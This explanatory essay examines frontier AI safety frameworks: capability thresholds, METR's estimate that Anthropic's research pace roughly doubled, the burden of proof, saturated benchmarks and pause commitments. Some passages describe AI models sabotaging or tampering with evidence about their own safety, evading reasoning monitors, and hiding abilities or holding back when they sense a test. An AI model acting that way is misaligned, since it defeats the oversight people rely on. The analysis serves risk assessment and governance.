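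These two judgements are compatible because the threshold marks a pace of progress, and the models that produce this pace may still be unable to do anything catastrophic. To be useful as an early warning, the threshold has to be reached while the risk is still low.

### METR's assessment of October's pace

On the same day, METR released a broader study. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

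The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. It included models Anthropic had never released, and dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it. This matters because a model can speed up research inside the company for months before its public release, or without ever being released.

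METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

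Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. The limitation to well-specified tasks matters because benchmarks need questions with clear answers, and there is no clear answer to which experiment is worth running.

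*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

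Staff also said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This is close to Cotra's tenfold estimate, and she finds the match striking. It is weak support for her estimate, though, since METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and people may overrate a new tool. Even if everyone works 12 times as fast, the company can go no faster than its slowest necessary step, such as a long training run.

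The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason if faster AI progress is dangerous, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations anyway.

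The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz adds that the released models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate, but the unreleased ones make a lasting acceleration look more likely.

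### Had Anthropic crossed the line?

Cotra concluded from the public version of METR's study and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already reached "dramatic acceleration", though she had not worked on the study or seen the redacted parts.

Her reading is reasonable, but METR's central guesses fall slightly short of the policy's threshold if the policy is taken strictly. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would then be 1.2 times the old one. The policy requires double the pace expected without AI, and 2 / 1.2 is only about 1.7. With AI's share at 80%, the total speed-up would have to be about 2.7 for this ratio to reach two, which is towards the top of METR's range.

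The historical baseline presents a similar difficulty. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress, but METR compared the new pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was relatively slow for Anthropic. A faster baseline would make the speed-up smaller.

However, under the policy it is enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" the doubling, so it doesn't need to have observed any of this yet. Anthropic soon relied on that wording.

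### The filing and the system card

American law required Anthropic to file a prospectus describing the risks to its business before it could sell shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

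In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before that last filing, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. It added that the model did not seem close to being able to replace the company's research staff.

Both statements can be true. The system card is about one model, which had not reached either form of the threshold by itself, while the filing is about the company's rate of progress across several models, including some that did not exist yet. The company could therefore be on course to reach the threshold even though that model had not.

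Still, it is odd that a company can cross a capability threshold when none of its models has. The thresholds for biology and hacking describe what a model can do, so it is clear which model needs stronger safeguards. The research threshold describes a trend, which makes the consequences less clear. Anthropic promises an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed this threshold, but somebody has to decide whether the promise applies when only the trend has crossed it.

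Acting on a forecast is still probably right, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research that caused it is finished, and Anthropic had just admitted to noticing one acceleration late. But outsiders can't examine the forecast. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts for future models were among the material it had redacted from METR's study. Anthropic promised further reports.

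Anthropic's incentives also don't clearly favour either announcing that it had met the threshold or delaying. A company about to sell shares has a legal reason to disclose every serious risk, and it gains if investors believe its technology is improving faster than anyone else's. Both would encourage an announcement. But Anthropic also had a reason to delay, since meeting the threshold brings more duties under its own policy.

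### From doubled progress to runaway progress

A single doubling would be uncomfortable but manageable. The larger fear is that faster research produces better models, which make research faster again. Cotra thinks a simple extrapolation of that process leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

Whether this happens depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next. Suppose a model is 10 points better on some scale, and with its help researchers gain another 8 points, then 6.4, then about 5. The gains keep shrinking, and the total never exceeds 50. If the first 10 points instead lead to 12, then 14.4, then about 17, each round adds more than the last and progress runs away until something else limits it. (The figures are again only illustrative.)

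*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this loop into three stages. Better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that the first stage works better than he had believed, because AI labour seems to have grown a great deal while capabilities rose by about two years' worth.

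The loop seems most likely to fail at the middle stage. Researchers need compute for experiments, and more labour may stop helping when compute is short. Progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, so an extreme version of this objection now looks wrong. But as Davidson says, the evidence doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will stop the acceleration at several times today's pace. Some better methods may also work only on larger models, in which case researchers would have to wait for larger computers. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

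Davidson seems right to conclude that the evidence makes an explosion more likely but not inevitable. After one measured doubling, a loop that is just starting to run away would look much the same as one that will level off at four times the old pace. Even if the loop leveled off there, governments and safety researchers would have a quarter of the time they had planned on.

### Thresholds for loss of control

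The oldest threshold of this kind is for self-replication, which Anthropic placed at level three in 2023. In October 2024 the company turned it into a checkpoint, which led to more testing and faster preparation but did not by itself require stronger safeguards. The checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. At the level Anthropic first specified, people could probably still find and shut down a copied model. General skill at software work was also a sign that a model was getting closer to being able to do AI research, and the company introduced a separate threshold for that at the same time.

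Anthropic's present threshold for misaligned systems concerns irreversible sabotage. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. These systems need only a "moderate" capacity to pursue goals on their own and to deceive.

So the threshold depends on a model's position as well as its ability. The same model might cross it inside an AI company, where it could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety, but not when it answers questions from the public. A company that has its models do more of its research moves closer to this threshold, even if the models don't improve. This partly makes up for a gap in the research threshold, which ignores how much a company depends on AI as long as the pace of research is steady.

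In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk in this area from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The estimate covered Mythos 5 and a stronger internal model, Model 2, which the company did not plan to release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the "low" estimate by arguing that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment.

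Each claim leaves some room for error, so an outside check is valuable. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) provided one for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. But reviewers who see only the company's own account can judge its reasoning much better than its facts. METR had far more access for its study of research speed.

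Google DeepMind's 2025 levels focus on a model's ability to evade human control. At the first level, a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control without added safeguards. One such safeguard is a program that checks the model's written reasoning for signs that it plans to do so. At the second level, monitoring the model's outputs, including that reasoning, would not be enough to detect or rule out the danger.

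Google's approach is easier to test, because a tester can set tasks for stealth and awareness but can't test a model for how much a company will come to rely on it. However, Google's levels could miss a fairly unsophisticated model that might do serious damage if staff had stopped checking its work.

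## Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

No test gives a yes or no answer on any of these thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) leaves open how a developer should determine that a model has crossed one. Companies gather indirect evidence and make a judgement, so how they act when the evidence is unclear matters a lot.

### From test scores to a judgement

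Developers can't safely test most dangerous abilities directly, so they use proxy tests, which measure something harmless that should correlate with the dangerous ability. For biological weapons, the test might be to write a plan or solve a sequence design problem. For AI research, many people use a model's "time horizon" as the proxy.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this measure works. METR has more than a hundred software tasks and has timed skilled professionals on most of them. It gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. For GPT-5 it was about two hours and 17 minutes, but its success varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours,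 it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A model may score low only because the testers didn't bring out its full ability. To do this, which they call "elicitation", testers give the model tools, enough computing time and a program that manages its work. METR tries different set-ups on a few practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model got its result by cheating. All this usually takes at least one or two weeks.

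How hard the testers try matters because an attacker may try harder. If a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts, ten independent attempts will produce at least one correct answer about 89% of the time, though the attacker would still have to recognise it. Repeated attempts are a basic technique, yet Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out techniques of this kind. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, and began tracking such gaps.

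Google wants its tests for dangerous abilities to be conservative, because it accepts that other people may put much more effort into drawing out those abilities than it does in testing. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to work significantly harder at that than its own staff. When testing for AI research ability, it may also use evidence of how much its models speed up its own work.

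Experts then assess what the benchmark scores leave out, though the developer makes the final determination. Some of the outside specialists who tested Claude Opus 4 for dangerous abilities in 2025 told Anthropic that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Such impressions are hard for anyone else to check. METR (2026) was uncertain, but thought Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgement on access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit METR's summary.

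### Who has to prove what

A company may be unable to show either that a model has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't. The burden of proof then determines when precautions begin. They begin late if the company must prove that the model is dangerous, but if it must prove that the model is still below the threshold, they begin as soon as it can no longer do so.

A rule that required proof of danger might have delayed safeguards against biological weapons by at least a year and a half. Anthropic switched on its level-three safeguards in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the lower biological threshold. As of December 2026, no public demonstration, including the best laboratory trial, has shown that a model enables a science graduate to make such a weapon.

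Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the relevant threshold. It had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below, but that model had improved on some proxy tasks for biological weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic then decided to apply the stronger safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards to be ready before they became necessary, and it expected to need practice in running them.

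Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks. Anthropic released the model before it had finished evaluating it, and explained that these evaluations take longer as a model approaches a threshold. The company said it might return to the older safeguards if Opus 4 turned out not to need the new ones. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic tested in the same period, had improved less and did not come close to the threshold.

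Anthropic called the decision proactive, which fairly describes its early preparation. By the time of release, however, its own rule seems to have left it little choice. Anthropic could not say that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold, so it had to apply the safeguards or hold the model back until it could say so. Such a rule is useful because it would have required this even if the company had been less cautious.

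OpenAI reasoned similarly about ChatGPT agent and Astra. It also could not rule out High hacking ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work.

Under this approach, a company that has already taken the precaution has less reason to finish the investigation. And if the company says only "We cannot rule it out", outsiders learn that the model might be dangerous, but not whether the company thinks the chance is 3% or 60%.

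### Safety margins and Google's Tracked levels

A model can improve between one test and the next, so a developer needs to act while the model is still some way below the level where it believes the danger begins. Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far below" implies a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. The company's 2023 policy specified a sixfold margin in effective compute, which it dropped in October 2024.

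In its review of the first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the old sixfold margin, and had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought numerical predictions might become necessary later. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

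How long a margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate it grows about 5.9-fold in six months (√35 ≈ 5.9), so a sixfold margin would last almost exactly until the next test. At double the pace, the margin would last about three months.

Google uses "alert thresholds", set slightly below its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), for the same purpose. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds. It may also move a threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. This is sensible if the threshold was in the wrong place, but it leaves that decision to the company whose model triggered the alert.

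The Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) that Google added in April 2026 mark smaller dangers that a model may already pose, unlike alert thresholds, which indicate that a severe danger may be near.

| | Tracked Capability Level | Critical Capability Level |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | Significant but not severe | Severe |
| Areas covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; stealth and situational awareness | The same weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; AI research |
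| Alert threshold | None specified | Yes |
| Evidence needed for release | An assessment of the remaining risk | The same, plus a safety case (a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable) |
| Protection against theft | Whatever Google judges adequate | A recommended security level for each CCL |

The two TCLs place the burden of proof differently. The stealth and situational awareness TCL applies as soon as Google "cannot rule out" the danger. The weapons TCL applies only when a model creates a "material risk" of an attack, so Google must first find that risk. The framework doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a model good at stealth might hide the evidence, which makes it unreasonable to wait for proof.

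### Opus 4.5 and 4.6: when the tests ran out

By early 2026 Anthropic was having the same trouble with AI R&D-4, its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to set out the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it repeated a warning it had given with Opus 4.5 that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

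*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a member of METR's staff, reports that Anthropic could clear earlier models with automated tests, but that Opus 4.6 had saturated them. Anthropic therefore based its determination on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said that the model could not do the job. This is probably the small staff survey that METR criticised in May.

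The researchers may well have been right, since they used the model every day and knew what the job involved. But outsiders can't repeat that experience the way they can repeat a benchmark, and the researchers knew that answering yes would create work for their employer.

Anthropic found a partial way around the problem. As with Opus 4, it was easier to take the precaution than to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, without first settling that question. It published the Opus 4.6 report along with its determination, so it did much of what the threshold would have required while maintaining that the model was below it.

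Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten policy left this threshold out. The company's regular risk reports on all its models are arguably more useful than a threshold that nobody can locate. But Anthropic removed the threshold just as it was becoming unsure whether its models had crossed it, which is when outsiders had most reason to want it.

### How sure a company needs to be

One way to decide under this kind of uncertainty is to compare the harm from the two possible mistakes. In a false alarm, the company guards a harmless model, which uses computing power and blocks some legitimate work. In a miss, it leaves a dangerous model unguarded. Let the harm be 1 for a false alarm and 50 for a miss, and let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

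Expected cost of adding the safeguards = (1 − p) × 1

Expected cost of doing without them = p × 50

Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. If a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm, the company should apply the safeguards when Rp is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/(1 + R). If a miss is 50 times as bad, the cutoff is 1/51, or about 2%.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm (R) | Act when the probability of crossing is above |
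|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% |

At a ratio of 50, a company that is 95% sure its model is below the threshold should still add the safeguards. This is a fairly strong argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer. It doesn't support taking "cannot rule out" literally, because nobody can rule anything out completely, and at this ratio a 1% chance of being above the threshold is small enough to ignore. Anthropic's statement in September that Mythos 5.1 was below the upper biological threshold "with some uncertainty" is hard to judge because "some uncertainty" could mean 1% or 30%.

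The calculation also assumes that safeguards work perfectly. If they prevent only half the harm, adding them to a dangerous model saves 25 instead of 50, and the company should add them when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/26, or about 4%. But a company that can remove the safeguards later, as Anthropic planned to do if Opus 4 proved not to need them, loses less from a false alarm and should act at a lower probability.

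Existential risk makes the ratio very hard to set. Suppose the figure of 50 comes from an attack that would kill 1,000 people, so that a false alarm counts for as much as 20 deaths. If a miss also has a one-in-a-million chance of eventually leading to human extinction, that adds 8,300 expected deaths, counting only the 8.3 billion people alive today. The ratio rises to 465 (9,300 / 20), and the company should act if the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above about 0.2%. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, the same chance adds 10 billion expected deaths, the ratio is about 500 million, and the company should act above one in 500 million. No test could clear a model by that standard. The two answers differ about a millionfold because of a philosophical disagreement about whether to count future lives, and the one-in-a-million chance is itself a guess.

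Such huge numbers don't always favour caution, either. A false alarm might also raise the risk of extinction a little, for example by slowing down safety research or letting a more careless company take the lead. If a miss raises that risk by one in a million and a false alarm raises it by one in 50 million, the number of future lives cancels out and a miss is again 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate either probability.

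### Why the tests are getting weaker

A test can help show that a model is below a threshold only if the model fails some of it. Opus 4.6 succeeded on more than 80% of METR's tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) points out that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and had often estimated how long those take humans instead of measuring it. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that METR's chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

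Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Timing two people on each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and probably cost more than $1 million, and models may master the tasks before the set is finished. The essay predicts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the best models. Biology has a similar problem. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI finding that the publicly described benchmarks for biological risk are "essentially entirely saturated".

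The effect on a decision can be large. Take a company that starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and a test that 90% of dangerous models pass but only 30% of safe ones do. If the model fails, the chance falls to 1.6%, which is below the 2% line, and the company can do without the safeguards. If every new model passes, safe or not, the result tells the company nothing and the chance stays at 10%. It should then add the safeguards, although it has found no new evidence of danger. (The percentages are illustrative.)

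A different problem is that models may behave differently, or even hide what they can do, when they think they are being tested. Longterm Wiki reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested 58% of the time. That figure is second-hand and concerns a model from 2025, and a model that notices a test doesn't necessarily do worse on it. But a modest amount of deliberate failure would matter. If dangerous models in the example held back so that only half of them passed, a failed test would leave the chance of danger at about 7%, and the company could no longer clear any model this way.

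Even an honest score is less precise than it looks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size matters less to a forecaster, who mostly needs the trend, than to a company deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

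Time horizons are also a poor measure of safety margins. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, using 228 tasks and 26 models, that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A tenfold margin could therefore be wide or narrow depending on where it starts.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, also concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and some that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs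 useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Such tasks leave models plenty of room to improve, but a person has to grade each answer, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

Scores can also make a model look more capable than it is. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI likewise reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its staff than on METR's original ones. These results offer some reassurance about the automation of research, where a company needs reliable work, but much less about weapons or hacking, where an attacker can fail many times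 and needs to succeed only once.

### How developers and testers respond

Developers mostly accept that the tests have these limits. The Frontier Model Forum defends capability thresholds by arguing that risks are even harder to measure. This is true, but it doesn't help a company that can no longer tell from its tests whether its model is below the threshold.

Some complaints about elicitation are easier to address. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objected that METR didn't test models inside Claude Code or Codex, the programs many software engineers use them with. It attributed much of the practical improvement during 2025 to these programs rather than to the models. METR's description of its method now lists both programs among the set-ups it can choose from.

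Companies are also relying more on evidence from outside the tests. Google reviews incidents after release and the pace of its own research. Anthropic's current research threshold likewise depends on the pace of research it observes or expects. This avoids the problem of saturated benchmarks, but it did not prevent the dispute in November over whether the company had met the threshold.

Outside reviewers with access to a company's internal evidence could settle some of these disputes. The METR employee's essay recommends such reviews, partly because people may reasonably distrust a survey that a developer runs on its own staff. METR's November study of Anthropic came close to this kind of review, but the public still has to take a lot on trust because of the redactions.

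More basically, the same essay argues that everyone looking for a better test seems to assume the result will be reassuring. If models keep improving, an accurate test will eventually show that a model is dangerous, and the developer will then have to rely on its safeguards.

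## What precautions each step brings, and how binding they are

A developer whose model crosses a threshold has four main precautions to choose from: filtering dangerous requests, limiting who may use the model, protecting the model's files against theft, and halting release or development until the first three are properly in place. Halting costs the most, and developers have attached the most conditions to it.

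### Filters, access limits and theft

Anthropic's level-three safeguards for biological weapons rely mainly on classifiers that check both users' requests and the model's answers, though trusted users can get exemptions. The company also pays outsiders who report ways around the classifiers. Since October 2024 it has required only access controls and monitoring for its own staff and sufficiently trusted users.

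Filters work only on copies of the model that the company runs itself. Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without any filter. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ranked defences against such theft into five security levels (SLs) in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level should probably stop a certain class of attack and anything weaker.

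| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur's attempt | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional's opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A standard operation by a leading state hacking agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
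| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The big step is from SL3 to SL4, which means defending against a state that can intercept communications and protect its hackers from prosecution. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it noted that RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible". RAND also thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

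Even the level-three standard has become narrower. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a foreign state from the list of attackers its level-three security had to stop. The company argued that the danger at the lower biological threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft. Jailbreaks may be the more likely route, but a thief could post the weights online, which would give everyone an unguarded model at once.

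### What OpenAI, Meta and Google require

A model that reaches OpenAI's High threshold needs safeguards in place before release. One that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, because it could be stolen or cause harm inside the company. The 2025 framework also called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified the Critical safeguards.

The first real case was milder than that suggests, since OpenAI paused only part of its internal work on Astra.

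Meta's 2025 framework also has levels called High and Critical, but it is stricter about release. A High model would help significantly with one of Meta's threat scenarios without being enough to carry it out. Meta would keep such a model within a core research team until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level. Meta would stop developing a Critical model, which is one that would "uniquely enable" a scenario. Because of the word "uniquely", a model might not count as Critical if some other tool could do the same thing.

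In 2025, Google DeepMind recommended security level SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research, and the higher level SL4 for one that could automate it.

| Developer | Lower step | Upper step |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | High: safeguards before release | Critical: safeguards during development as well, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Meta, 2025 | High: no release until the risk is moderate | Critical: stop development |
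| Google, 2026 | Tracked: an assessment of the remaining risk | Critical: a safety case before release, and a recommended security level |

### Anthropic's two sets of precautions

For each of its four thresholds, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
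| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as level three | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend these protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same case for well-resourced attackers, with security near SL4 |
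| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how Anthropic monitors them | Make a strong case that the models won't carry out irreversible sabotage |
| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test the models' alignment, and publish reports with outside review | Make the case even for attackers backed by leading states, with security near SL4 and controls on the company's own staff |

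Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommendations for known weapons and for misaligned systems. It has not promised to take the policy's strictest precautions, which cover novel weapons and automated research. It doesn't forecast whether it will meet its recommendations for novel weapons, and for automated research it says that it alone can't guarantee the safety of "AI this advanced".

The precautions for automated research are very strict. A developer would have to show that malicious employees with the highest level of access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe, and the controls would have to apply to the chief executive too. The developer would also have to allow for the possibility that its AI systems had tampered with the evidence about their own safety.

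Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research. The recommendations for this step now describe what Anthropic believes a company in its own position should be able to show, while its firm plans are mostly for research, monitoring and reports.

The recommended level of security, however, depends on the strongest plausible attacker who is not subject to a credible safety regime. If all developers in two countries accepted such a regime, neither country would have to treat the other as a threat to its model weights, so an agreement could make the precautions cheaper as well as more common.

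### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, the rewrite of 24 February 2026, removed that language.

Anthropic gave three reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it could rarely be certain a model had crossed one. The US government had become more interested in competition and growth than in safety. And while level-three safeguards had been practical, the higher ones might be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

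The underlying argument is that if one company pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused may no longer be able to do useful safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to plan for.

Suppose, for illustration, that four developers each add a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, or about 4% in total. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 3%. But if the other three were relying on its safety research, losing it might raise their risk to 1.5% each. The total would then be about 4.5%, and the pause would have made the world more dangerous. So the argument depends on how much careless developers benefit from a careful one's work, and Anthropic's policy includes no estimate of this.

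*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, says the old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. The new policy weakens that incentive, which is an advantage when so much depends on the company's own judgement.

### When a rival is less careful

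Developers can also justify weaker precautions by pointing to marginal risk. If anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, a filter on a developer's own model may prevent very little harm.

But every company can say the same thing. If ten companies each add a half-percent chance of catastrophe, together they create a risk of about 5%, and each can truthfully say that nine-tenths of it comes from the others.

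OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the reduction publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

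That last condition still allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards substantially. If the careless developer blocks 60% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 99%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is the main limit, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

Google DeepMind openly acknowledged this problem a year before Anthropic's rewrite. In its February 2025 framework, the company recommended the precautions for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

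Anthropic also had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it widened. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version of its policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. So the promise to pause was already conditional before 2026, although many readers believed it was firm.

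The current policy lets Anthropic proceed despite a high industry-wide risk, partly on the ground that its own contribution is small. If it does, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if their marginal risk is small.

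It makes three further commitments that depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
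- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

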